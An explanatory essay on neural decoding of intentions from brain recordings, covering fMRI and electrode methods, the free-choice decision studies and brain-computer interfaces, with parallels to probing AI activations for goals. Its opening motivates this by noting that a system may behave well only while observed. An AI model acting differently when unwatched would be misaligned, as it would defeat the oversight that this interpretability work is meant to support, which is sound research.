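# Reading intentions and values from brain activity, and what it suggests about reading the goals of AI systems

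## What it means to read a mental state from a recording

Neural decoding is the practice of inferring a mental state, such as what a person sees, intends or prefers, from a recording of that person's brain activity. A decoder is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activity go with which state. Decoders can work even when nobody knows how the brain produces the state. In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues used brain scans to predict, more often than chance, whether people had privately decided to add or subtract two numbers. AI researchers now apply the same technique to artificial neural networks, whose inner workings are also largely not understood. Both lines of work bear on whether an observer can learn a system's goals from its internal states without knowing how the system works.

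The obvious alternative is to watch the system's behaviour, which is easy to observe and is what people ultimately care about. But behaviour covers only the situations that have come up so far. An employee who would steal if the cameras failed acts just like an honest one while the cameras work. Asking helps only if the answer is sincere. In *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, Tong and Pratte (2012) distinguish "brain reading" from "mind reading" by whether the experimenter could have observed the same thing without a decoder. Identifying the painting a volunteer is looking at is only brain reading, because the experimenter could have looked over her shoulder. Identifying a painting she is imagining is mind reading, because the experimenter could otherwise only ask her and hope for an honest answer. Goals are like the imagined painting in that an observer can't see them directly.

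A similar worry applies to neural networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but that it would be odd to say the program has a model of the game. People often want to know whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike the test data, and a perfect score on the test data doesn't settle that.

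### What the instruments pick up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the oxygen in nearby blood. When neurons become more active, local blood flow increases more than oxygen consumption does, so the blood there becomes richer in oxygen. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at 10–15%. Oxygen-poor blood distorts the scanner's magnetic field, so the image brightens when there is less of it, typically by less than 1%. The brightening peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade, so the responses to two thoughts a second apart overlap.

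The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes typically about 3 mm on a side. Each voxel contains tens of thousands of neurons or more, though estimates vary widely. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) cites a figure of about 40,000 for visual cortex, while *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a density of tens of thousands per cubic millimetre, which implies several hundred thousand or more per voxel. The signal also drops out near the air-filled sinuses, including in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where many neurons respond to the value of options.

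An implanted electrode records the brain's electrical activity directly. According to *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012), a microelectrode picks up the spikes (the brief pulses by which neurons signal) of single neurons right at its tip, the pooled spiking of small populations within 0.1 to 0.3 mm, and slower voltage changes, called local field potentials, from tissue up to 3 mm away. Electrodes can record with fine timing, but they cover little of the brain. In the monkey recordings of *Live Spike Sorting of Large-scale Neural Recordings* (2026), one probe sampled spikes 30,000 times a second on 384 channels, which together spanned less than 4 mm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the Utah array, a widely used grid of electrodes, yields well below 150 distinguishable neurons in humans, and the newer Neuropixels probes yield up to about 100. Implantation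 requires brain surgery, so the people who supply such data are nearly always patients.

fMRI covers the whole brain without surgery, and the price is ambiguity about what the signal stands for. It follows local field potentials more closely than spikes, and Logothetis describes experiments in which the blood response stayed at full strength while spiking had stopped entirely. Nor does it easily distinguish excitation from inhibition. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (BOLD is the technical name for the fMRI signal), measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, consumption had moved in the opposite direction. That is bad news for anyone who takes a brighter voxel to be a harder-working one. It is much less of a problem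 for a decoder, which needs the signal to differ reliably between two states and doesn't need anyone to know why it differs.

### From labelled trials to a prediction

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), for example, researchers decoded which of 24 objects a person was seeing. Each trial's label was the object on the screen. In each of 12 scanning runs, the researchers estimated how strongly every voxel responded to every object. The list of responses from one brain region was the pattern for that object in that run. They averaged the runs in groups of three to reduce noise, which left four patterns per object. They then trained a classifier to tell two objects apart using three of the four sets of patterns, and tested it on the fourth. They rotated the sets so that each served once as the test, and averaged the accuracy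 over all pairs of objects. Guessing between two objects gives 50% accuracy.

Labels were easy to get there because the experimenters chose the pictures. For an intention or a preference, the label has to come from what the person later does or says. Researchers call such an independent way of knowing the state the ground truth, and because decoding needs it, decoding always depends partly on behaviour. They hope to train the decoder when behaviour is a fair guide to the state, then rely on it when behaviour isn't.

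The classifier in such experiments is usually linear. It multiplies the activity of each voxel by a weight, adds up the results and checks which side of zero the total falls on:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of voxel $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant offset. The decoder predicts one state if $s$ is positive and the other if $s$ is negative. Training looks for the weights and offset that classify as many of the training patterns as possible correctly.

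A made-up case with two voxels shows how weights can help distinguish intentions. Suppose a person intends to press either a left or a right button. On four "left" trials the voxel values are (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5), and on four "right" trials they are (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 4). A cut-off on either voxel alone gets at most five of the eight trials right. Averaging the two voxels doesn't help, because the averages are the same for both intentions. But with weights of −1 and +1 and no offset, $s = x_2 - x_1$, which is +1 on every "left" trial and −1 on every "right" one. Each voxel was unreliable alone because of a fluctuation that the two shared, of the kind that a change in breathing can cause across the whole brain, and the subtraction removes it. A new trial with values (6, 7) is also classified as "left", although neither voxel exceeded 5 in training.

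Decoding from the joint pattern in this way is called pattern analysis, and it can recover detail finer than a voxel. In 2005 Kamitani and Tong used 3 mm voxels to decode which edge orientation people were viewing. Neurons in primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) that prefer the same orientation cluster in columns less than a millimetre wide, so each voxel covers columns with many different preferences. Tong and Pratte's explanation is that each voxel happens to contain slightly more of some columns than of others, which biases its response weakly towards some orientations, and a decoder that pools many of these biases can predict the orientation robustly.

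With fewer test trials, accuracy must be further above chance to be convincing. Someone guessing between two options will get at least 70% right about 6% of the time on 20 trials, but almost never on 200. Accuracy also depends on the choice of cut-off, so many studies of AI systems report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In the button example, with ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.72 for voxel 1 alone and 1 for the difference between the voxels.

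A more powerful classifier may detect things that the recorded neurons do not, because it can do more of the computation itself. Tong and Pratte give the example of the retina. A sufficiently complex nonlinear decoder, given only the activity of the retina, could act as a detector for a cartoon of Bart Simpson's face, even though the retina contains no such detector. A linear decoder is less able to add this kind of computation.

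### The same procedure on a neural network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. To decode from a language model, a researcher runs labelled texts through it (say, favourable and unfavourable reviews), saves the activations at some layer, fits the decoder's weights and offset, and tests the result on texts she held back. The formula above still applies, with $x_i$ as the activation of unit $i$. This kind of decoder is called a probe, and fitting it doesn't change the network.

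Researchers can study an AI system under far better conditions than a brain. They can record every activation exactly, without surgery and without having to infer activity from blood flow. They can also repeat an input as often as they like, and overwrite any activation to see how the output changes. But a successful prediction still means the same thing as it does for a brain.

AI researchers keep probes simple for the same reason that neuroscientists do. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. It proves that if two networks give identical output scores, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map (stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting). A linear probe that works on one network therefore has an exact counterpart for the other, so its success doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.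 Linear probes can still miss information. On a task about agreement between tokens, the word fragments that language models process, a probe that could also multiply activations together beat the linear one by 0.17 to 0.20 in AUROC. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. The same is true for brains. De-Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which fMRI patterns from one area did not reveal which face was on display, although single neurons in that area fired differently for different faces.

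### Decodable, represented, used

A variable is *decodable* if an outside observer can train a decoder to predict it from the recorded activity, above chance, on data the decoder was not trained on. A variable is *represented* if the activity carries it in a form that some later part of the system can pick up. It is *used* if it helps to cause the system's behaviour, which researchers test by changing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Researchers often write "represented" when they have shown only "decodable", and de-Wit and colleagues object to this. They give the example of a thermostat in which current in the wire normally means that the heater is on. If each pulse of current instead switched the heater to whichever state it was not in, an engineer could measure the current perfectly and still not know whether a pulse had turned the heater on or off without looking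 at the heater.

Li and colleagues give the clearest example of a variable that can be decoded but isn't used. In their example, a layer's activations have two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. $Z_1$ contains a perfect record of some fact about the world, but all later layers take their input only from $Z_2$. A probe on the full layer will decode the fact with perfect accuracy, yet erasing $Z_1$ would not change any output. They think this could easily happen in practice, because in a layer with enough dimensions, some linear function of the activations will probably match some simple fact that the network never uses.

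In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The value of this single unit predicted whether a review was favourable. When they fixed the value at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive ones. This is evidence that the network uses the unit's value to generate text, which a probe's accuracy could not show, however high.

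It is harder to get evidence that a brain uses the pattern a decoder reads. de-Wit and colleagues discuss an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people sorted shapes into three categories, and decoders could identify the category from activity in several visual areas. The decoders' mistakes tended to match people's mistakes only in the lateral occipital cortex, an area that responds to objects. Mistakes on patterns from earlier visual areas were unrelated to people's answers. This suggests that the brain uses the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex and not the others, though the evidence is only a correlation. A decoder may also rely on a pattern that no part of the brain can receive, because an fMRI decoder pools activity from all of V1, while the next stage of visual processing takes its input from small patches of V1.

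For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a signal helps produce behaviour. A doctor who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious only needs a scan that indicates consciousness. It matters more for goals, because we read them to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tried. A signal that plays no part in producing the behaviour could stop tracking the goal in those situations.

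### Naming a variable and describing its mechanism

Saying that a unit stands for sentiment, or that a pattern stands for the intention to press the left button, only names a high-level variable that the system computes, even if that variable passes the test of intervention. A description of the mechanism would explain, step by step, how the system computes the variable from its inputs, and how the variable then produces the output. Radford and colleagues could steer their network without such a description. When Li and colleagues formalise the example, they group together everything between the text and the neuron as the network's "intermediate calculations".

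Brain emulation shows how much more a mechanism involves than a decoded variable. It is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The diary model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would contain the memory. A decoded variable lies somewhere between the two. Unlike the diary, it comes from inside the system, but it is only one of a great many quantities there.

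Researchers could decode orientation from 2005 on, but for years they disagreed about the mechanism that made it possible. Some credited the columns, and others credited a coarse, large-scale preference in visual cortex for lines that radiate from the centre of gaze. Both explanations predict the same accuracy on ordinary images, but they predict different results on images that cancel the radial preference. Tong and Pratte report that substantial orientation information remained when experimenters controlled for that preference. But experimenters could run that test only after someone had thought of the radial preference, which no one could have inferred from the original decoder's accuracy.

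## Reading a freely chosen intention before it is acted on

### What counts as an intention

*Unconscious Motives and Actions* sets out the standard philosophical account, in which an action is behaviour caused by an intention that represents it beforehand. An intention therefore has both a content and a causal role, and a decoder may recover the content without providing any evidence about the role.

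Neuroscientists often divide intentions into what to do, when to do it and whether to do it, following a model by Brass and Haggard. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* treats these as phases of a process, so a person may have settled one and not another. For example, someone who has decided to resign may not have picked a day, and may still change their mind.

A decoder meant to read intentions could mistakenly pick up states that often accompany them, such as motor preparation, attention and wishes. Motor preparation readies a particular movement, but a person can intend to subtract two numbers without knowing which finger will report the answer. Attention is what someone is concentrating on at the moment, but an intention to call the dentist tomorrow can last through an afternoon of thinking about other things. A wish involves no commitment, so a dieter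 can want the cake and intend to leave it. Ordinary speakers also seem to separate wishes from intentions. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* coded 322 descriptions of intentional actions for the features that people mentioned. Intention ranked first, and desire, coded separately, ranked fourth.

### Adding or subtracting

*Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known attempt to isolate an intention from what usually accompanies it. Eight volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner. At the word "select", each privately chose to add or subtract, then held that choice for between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds, without knowing how long the wait would be. Two two-digit numbers then appeared. Two seconds later, a screen showed four possible answers, which were the correct sum, the correct difference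 and two wrong numbers. The volunteers pressed the button that matched the position of their answer, so the researchers could tell which operation they had chosen. They picked a wrong number only about 5% of the time, so they were evidently doing the arithmetic.

The positions of the answers changed at random from trial to trial, so volunteers could not know during the wait which finger they would need. The decoder therefore could not have been reading a prepared finger movement. Earlier researchers had predicted left and right finger movements from scalp recordings, but Haynes and colleagues thought those signals probably reflected motor preparation.

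To find where the choice could be decoded, the researchers trained and tested a decoder on one small sphere of voxels at a time, throughout the prefrontal cortex. The highest accuracy during the wait was 71%, in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Accuracy was lower but still above chance in several regions further to the side. Once the volunteers started calculating, accuracy in the first medial region fell to chance. In another medial region, higher up and further back, the chosen task could be decoded during the calculation but not during the wait.

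Average activity in the medial prefrontal cortex did not differ between the two intentions, so the information lay in the pattern across voxels. This makes it less likely that the decoder was detecting which task was harder, since extra effort would probably have raised activity overall. Effort or attention could still have changed the pattern without changing the average. The experiment tested only the "what" part of an intention, because the computer decided when the volunteers would act and they could not choose not to act.

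### How much 71% tells an observer

The 71% is how often the researchers correctly classified patterns pooled across trials, not individual choices. Each volunteer completed eight scanning runs of 32 trials. For each run, Haynes and colleagues estimated one pattern for all the trials on which the person went on to add, and another for those on which the person went on to subtract. Each run served once as the test, so each volunteer supplied only 16 test cases, each pooling about 16 trials.

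Pooling reduces noise, so a decoder would presumably do worse on a single trial. If the noise is bell-shaped and independent from trial to trial, averaging 16 trials cuts it to a quarter, and an accuracy of 71% on averages corresponds to roughly 55% on single trials. Some noise probably persists throughout a run, which would make the true drop smaller. A more basic problem for mind reading is that the researchers used the volunteers' answers to sort the test trials into two groups before the decoder classified them. An observer trying to read an intention before the person acts doesn't have those answers.

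Even taken at face value, 71% is less than it sounds. A choice between two equally likely options contains one bit of information. If a decoder is right with probability $p$, and errs equally often on both options, each reading supplies

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p = 0.71$ this is 1 − 0.351 − 0.518, or about 0.13 bits. For $p = 0.57$, the accuracy in a later study of decisions, it is about 0.014 bits, roughly a ninth as much. An observer would need at least eight independent readings of the same intention at 71% to collect one full bit, and about 70 readings at 57%. In these experiments, moreover, a "reading" is a pattern pooled over many trials. At the 55% that the rough calculation gives for single trials, each reading would supply less than 0.01 bits.

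The scientific finding still holds. Haynes and colleagues asked whether the prefrontal cortex carries information about a specific intention, and a small but reliable effect is enough to show that it does.

### Predicting a choice before the person reports making it

The trials followed one another too quickly for Haynes and colleagues to examine the seconds before the volunteers chose. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) used a slower task. Volunteers watched a stream of letters that changed every half second, and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On about nine trials in ten, their reports placed the decision within a second of the press. The presses came 21.6 seconds into the trial on average, which left a long period before the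 decision to examine.

Decoders predicted which button someone would press with about 60% accuracy from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and from a region around the precuneus, towards the back of its inner surface. They could do so from signals recorded seven seconds before the reported decision. Allowing for the lag in blood flow, Soon and colleagues estimated that the underlying neural activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. Motor cortex was informative only around the time of the press, which suggests that people hadn't simply picked a button early and waited. Decoders could also predict *when* someone would press, from about five seconds ahead, but mainly from areas involved in planning movement, which fits the division between what and when.

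*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the button task in a more powerful scanner with 1 mm voxels, imaging only the front of the brain and analysing data from eleven people. Decoding accuracy rose above chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision and peaked at 57% just before it. The activity patterns also became more alike from one moment to the next as the decision approached. In interviews afterwards, the participants described their choices as spontaneous, and none recalled thinking about them between presses. A 2013 study returned to adding and subtracting. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) puts the accuracy at about 60% in all three studies.

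### Could the previous choice explain the prediction?

When people try to choose randomly between two options, they switch too often, so anyone who knows the last choice can guess the next one better than chance. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) illustrates this with the sequence S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S, where A is adding and S is subtracting. The sequence contains five of each, but S follows A three times out of five, and A follows S three times out of four. Someone who guessed the first choice at random and then always predicted a switch would expect to be right 65% of the time.

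Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, had already run both tasks without a scanner. They gave a classifier only each person's previous response. It predicted the next button press with 61.6% accuracy, about as well as the brain decoders had, and the next choice of arithmetic with 64.1%. If the scans contained some trace of the last choice, a decoder could use it in the same way. The original researchers analyzed equal numbers of left and right trials, but this doesn't fix the problem, because the trials before the selected ones can still be unbalanced.

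The 61.6% accuracy comes from the 12 participants who met the balance criterion that Soon and colleagues had used to select people for scanning. Across 19 of the 20 participants, accuracy was 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance. Selecting for balance may have made the problem worse, since people can keep left and right presses even by alternating.

*Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013), a check by the original group on its own data, found that the previous choice predicted the next with 64% accuracy in the 2008 study and 62% in the 2013 one. Once earlier choices were known, about 0.94 and 0.97 bits of uncertainty remained per choice, where perfect randomness would give 1. The choices were therefore close to random, but the 0.06 bits of information that earlier choices provided in the 2008 study is about twice what the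 formula above gives for a 60% readout. Allefeld and colleagues caution against comparing the accuracies directly, because the behavioural predictions concern single choices and the brain-based ones concern patterns pooled over a run. So the similar accuracies don't show that the decoder relied on the previous choice, and a brain decoder with more than 64% accuracy could still have relied on it.

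Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) ran a better test in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*. If the decoder predicts the next choice only through a trace of the last one, it should be much better at decoding the last one. Suppose the last choice predicts the next 64% of the time, and a decoder reads the last choice correctly on a single trial with probability $a$. Its accuracy on the next choice is then $0.64a + 0.36(1-a)$, so $a$ would have to be about 0.86 for that accuracy to reach 60%. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues reran their analysis with the labels shifted by one trial and found no significant information about the previous choice. Accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming choice than for the previous one.

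This is a strong reply to the idea of a leftover trace, but the early patterns could still depend on the previous choice in a subtler way. A person who tends to alternate may begin to lean towards the other button during the wait. The decoder could use that lean to predict the next choice, and shifting the labels would not reveal this. Lages and colleagues recommend decoding separately after each type of previous response, which would help to test for it. Bode and colleagues accept that a bias outside participants' awareness could contribute to the early patterns, but reply that the choice would still be predictable before participants were aware of it. That seems right, but predicting a lean is less of an achievement than detecting a decision. Accuracy of 57–60% could come from either a noisy reading of a settled choice or a clear reading of a slight preference.

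Scalp recordings give some support to the idea that the decision comes late. Jeay Bizot (2023) compared instructed, preplanned and spontaneous button presses. Preparatory activity began a second or more before the spontaneous presses, but a classifier could not predict which button people would press until very close to the movement. Scalp electrodes might miss the fine patterns that fMRI picks up, so this doesn't refute the earlier studies.

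### An intention, or one of two known tasks?

In the adding and subtracting experiment, the researchers knew both options in advance and had labelled examples of each from the same person. The decoder could only output "add" or "subtract", even if a volunteer secretly planned to multiply or to press a button at random. *Decoding Intentions*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, suggests that someone "intending to subtract" might have spent the wait keeping the mental routine for subtraction ready, picturing a minus sign, or repeating the word to herself. Any of these could produce a distinctive pattern. The post also proposes a good test, which is to ask people to hold the intention of adding in mind while knowing that they will subtract. The decoder should then output "subtract" if it detects intentions, and "add" if it detects whatever the person is rehearsing.

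Free choice may have little effect on how the brain encodes an intention. Wisniewski, Goschke and Haynes (2016), in *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions in a fronto-parietal network*, found similar encoding whether people chose a task or followed a cue. This helps in training a decoder, because an experimenter who assigns the tasks knows the labels for certain. But it also suggests that the decoder reads the task someone is ready to perform, regardless of who chose it.

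Participants also had no reason to care which option they chose. Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary decisions like these with deliberate ones and found neural differences large enough to cast doubt on generalising from one kind to the other. Uithol, Görgen and colleagues (2023) found in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* that a decoder can fail when the context changes, even for simple actions.

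The safest description of the result is that Haynes and colleagues could read which of two known tasks a person was holding ready. A task held ready is a large part of an ordinary intention, and they could read it without any visible behaviour. They did not show that the pattern helped to cause the later calculation, and Bode and colleagues say that their own study can't show this for the button presses. None of these experiments tested whether a decoder could detect that someone had changed her mind. The difference between a task held ready and a full intention matters in practice. Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues (*Implicit mechanisms of intention*, 2022) found that the posterior parietal cortex encodes a movement before people feel the urge to make it, and that a machine controlled by this early signal can act too soon.

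## Reading intended movements for brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, and they decode intentions far more accurately than the experiments on adding and subtracting did. Most users are paralysed, but their motor cortex, the strip of brain that directs movement, still responds when they try to move. The interfaces usually decode an attempt, already under way, to move a hand or say a word, which is a narrower kind of intention than a plan to subtract.

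### How a group of neurons points in a direction

A single neuron in motor cortex gives only a rough indication of where the arm is going. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. Of the 282 neurons they studied, 224 followed a simple rule. Each fired fastest for reaches in one "preferred" direction, and more slowly the further a reach departed from it:

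$$d = b + k\cos\theta$$

Here $d$ is the firing rate, $b$ is the neuron's middle rate, $k$ is how strongly direction affects the firing rate, and $\theta$ is the angle between the reach and the preferred direction. A reach 30° away from the preferred direction produces 87% of the maximum increase. Reaches 30° to either side produce the same rate, so one neuron's firing rate isn't enough to distinguish them.

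A group of neurons can. Georgopoulos and colleagues treated each neuron as an arrow along its preferred direction $\mathbf{C}_i$. The arrow's length is the change in the neuron's firing rate, and it flips around if the rate falls below the middle. Adding up the arrows gives the population vector:

$$\mathbf{P} = \sum_i (d_i - b_i)\,\mathbf{C}_i$$

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, each with a middle rate of 20 spikes per second and a $k$ of 10. During a reach aimed 30° above rightward, they fire at 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15 spikes per second. The first neuron is firing 8.7 above its middle rate, so it contributes 8.7 to the right. The third prefers left but is firing 8.7 below its middle rate, so it also contributes 8.7 to the right. The other two each contribute 5 upward. The total is 17.3 to the right and 10 up, which points 30° above rightward and matches the reach. If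 noise added 5 spikes per second to the first neuron, the estimate would be off by only about 6°, and with hundreds of neurons one noisy cell would matter much less.

To steer a cursor, a decoder also needs speed. *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* found that firing rates in monkeys' motor cortex vary with speed as well as direction. In the simplest case, where the changes in firing are proportional to speed, a reach at half speed halves every arrow. For $N$ neurons with the same $k$ and evenly spread preferred directions in a plane, the intended velocity is then

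$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{2}{Nk}\,\mathbf{P}$$

as a fraction of the speed at which $k$ was measured. In the example, $\mathbf{P}$ has a length of 20 at full speed and 10 at half speed, and dividing by 20 gives 1 and 0.5.

The even spread matters because adding a second neuron that prefers right would change the decoded direction of the same reach from 30° to 21°. Decoders can avoid this error by learning a separate weight for each neuron from data, like the linear classifiers described earlier, but with a velocity as the output.

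The population vector can also show the direction of a movement before it starts. Georgopoulos and colleagues report that when monkeys had to wait between half a second and three seconds before reaching, the vector pointed in the direction of the coming reach during the wait.

### The target as well as the path

The posterior parietal cortex, behind the motor cortex, also carries information about where a movement should end. For *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human* (2015), Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues implanted two grids of 96 electrodes there in a man with all four limbs paralysed. He saw a target, waited after it disappeared, and imagined reaching for it. On some trials a mask hid the moving cursor, so the neurons could not be responding to the sight of it. Of 124 neurons tuned to location, 54% encoded only the path of the reach, 19% only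 its target, and 27% both.

Using activity from fewer than 30 neurons during the wait, the researchers could identify which of four targets he had in mind with more than 90% accuracy. This figure somewhat overstates the accuracy, because they combined neurons from several days and searched for the set that worked best.

Many neurons responded differently when the man imagined reaching for a target than when he moved his eyes to it, and some distinguished his left arm from his right. One neuron fired when he imagined moving his hand to his mouth, but not to his chin or ear. Attention to a spot on the screen doesn't explain these differences. Still, the "goal" here is a place to reach for. Aflalo and colleagues suggest that the area might also encode wishes, such as wanting the television on, but they did not test this.

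fMRI can distinguish some imagined movements without surgery. Pilgramm, de Haas and colleagues (2015), in *Motor imagery of hand actions*, told three imagined hand actions apart more often than chance in 20 volunteers. But the scanner took 2.5 seconds to produce each image of the brain, which is much too slow for steering a cursor.

### From cursors to sentences

For years the fastest way to type with an electrode implant was to steer a cursor around an on-screen keyboard. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes the landmark cursor-typing system. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports a cursor-typing speed of about 39 correct characters per minute.

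Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, more than doubled that speed. Their one participant, paralysed from the neck down, tried to write letters by hand while imagining he was holding a pen. He reached 90 characters per minute with 5.4% of characters wrong. An autocorrect program applied afterwards cut the average error to 0.89%. When he composed his own answers to questions, he wrote about 74 characters per minute with 8.5% wrong.

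A whole letter is easier to decode than a straight line. Letters bend in different ways at different moments, which gives the decoder more chances to tell them apart, while lines in neighbouring directions produce similar activity throughout. Willett and colleagues found that the neural patterns for letters were on average 72% farther from their nearest neighbour than those for straight lines.

Decoding attempted speech is faster still, and two earlier implants did so at 62 and 78 words per minute, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (bdnews24.com, 2026). In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use of an implant by a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He has 256 electrodes in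 the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make, and a language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 per minute, compared with fewer than seven per minute through expert interpreters or a head-controlled mouse. By his own strict ratings, 53% of his sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right.

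The decoder got 99.2% of words right when he copied sentences from a screen. In those tests, its accuracy exceeded 99% when he voiced the words at about 31 words per minute, but was 96.5% at his top speed of about 50, when he mouthed them silently. He could also move a cursor by imagining hand movements, at 2.9 bits per second, compared with about 0.13 bits per pooled reading in the adding and subtracting experiment.

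Other work has extended what users can do. Paradromics (2026), a neurotechnology company, announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had held a live phone call in her own words. *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a system that decodes speech and gestures together. Its decoders did better on the combination when trained on people doing both at once than when trained on each separately. So even with a willing user, training a decoder on two actions separately may not prepare it well for decoding them together.

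Attempting to speak is tiring, and some users would prefer just to imagine the words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) had three people with severely impaired speech silently say sentences shown on a screen, and decoded them in real time. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the intended sentence, was 14–33% with a 50-word vocabulary and 26–54% with 125,000 words. Activity during inner speech resembled a weaker version of activity during attempted speech, which helps explain why electrodes placed to record attempted speech can also pick up inner speech.

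### What the user contributes

These systems work partly because the electrodes record in fine detail, close to where the brain controls the movement. They also depend heavily on the user's effort.

The user supplies the labels for the training data. By the end of their tests, Willett and colleagues had 572 training sentences, which took 7.3 hours to record. The participant's hand barely moved, so no one could see when he began each letter, and the researchers had to borrow speech recognition methods that don't need the timing. They still relied on him to attempt the letters on the screen. At home, Card and colleagues' participant supplied further labels by confirming which sentences were correct. In *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*, Duke University School of Medicine describes the need to collect data from each patient separately as a major barrier to wider use.

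The user also sees the output and can adapt. The man with ALS began by voicing his words, then found that mouthing them took less effort and switched without being told to. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. The participant in Aflalo and colleagues' study could raise or lower the firing of particular neurons by imagining particular actions, such as rotating his shoulder or touching his nose.

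Regular use also lets researchers keep up with drift, the gradual change in what the electrodes record. An electrode can start or stop picking up a neuron within hours, perhaps because the electrodes shift slightly or because the brain itself changes. Willett and colleagues retrained their decoder every day. In a later analysis, skipping the retraining for two to seven days left 11.1% of characters wrong. Retraining on output corrected by a language model reduced this to 7.3% without extra work from the user. Card and colleagues built similar recalibration into daily use. Their decoder kept training in the background on new sentences, and the system applied an update only if it improved performance on sentences held back for testing.

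Some of the accuracy comes from knowledge of English rather than from the brain. In the handwriting study, autocorrection reduced the share of words containing an error from 25% to 3.4%. This knowledge is a great help to someone writing ordinary sentences, but it can also make mistakes look plausible. For example, the man with ALS marked the output "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. Anyone reading a person's goals would lack such a good guide to which answers are likely, and might not have a user who could point out the mistakes.

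### If the user stops cooperating

A person who refused to cooperate from the start could make the training labels wrong by thinking of a different word from the one on the screen. If she could see the decoder's output, she could also learn what causes errors. Recalibration would be harder too, since she wouldn't confirm correct sentences or keep producing text to retrain the decoder on.

However, someone who has already trained a decoder and later wants privacy may still be exposed. Their neural signals would still be there, and the handwriting results suggest that an old decoder can remain useful for days without retraining. Kunz and colleagues also found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech above chance in all three people they tested, so it is reasonable to worry about what such a device might pick up by accident.

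They tested this with tasks that encourage inner speech without asking for it. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick to match. Decoders could read each position in the sequence from her speech area before she moved, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The decoders could not read the direction when she had only one arrow to remember, even though the hand movements were the same, so the signal probably did not come from preparing to move her hand. In another task, two people counted coloured shapes. The decoder could output only numbers and decoded each one independently of the last, yet the numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

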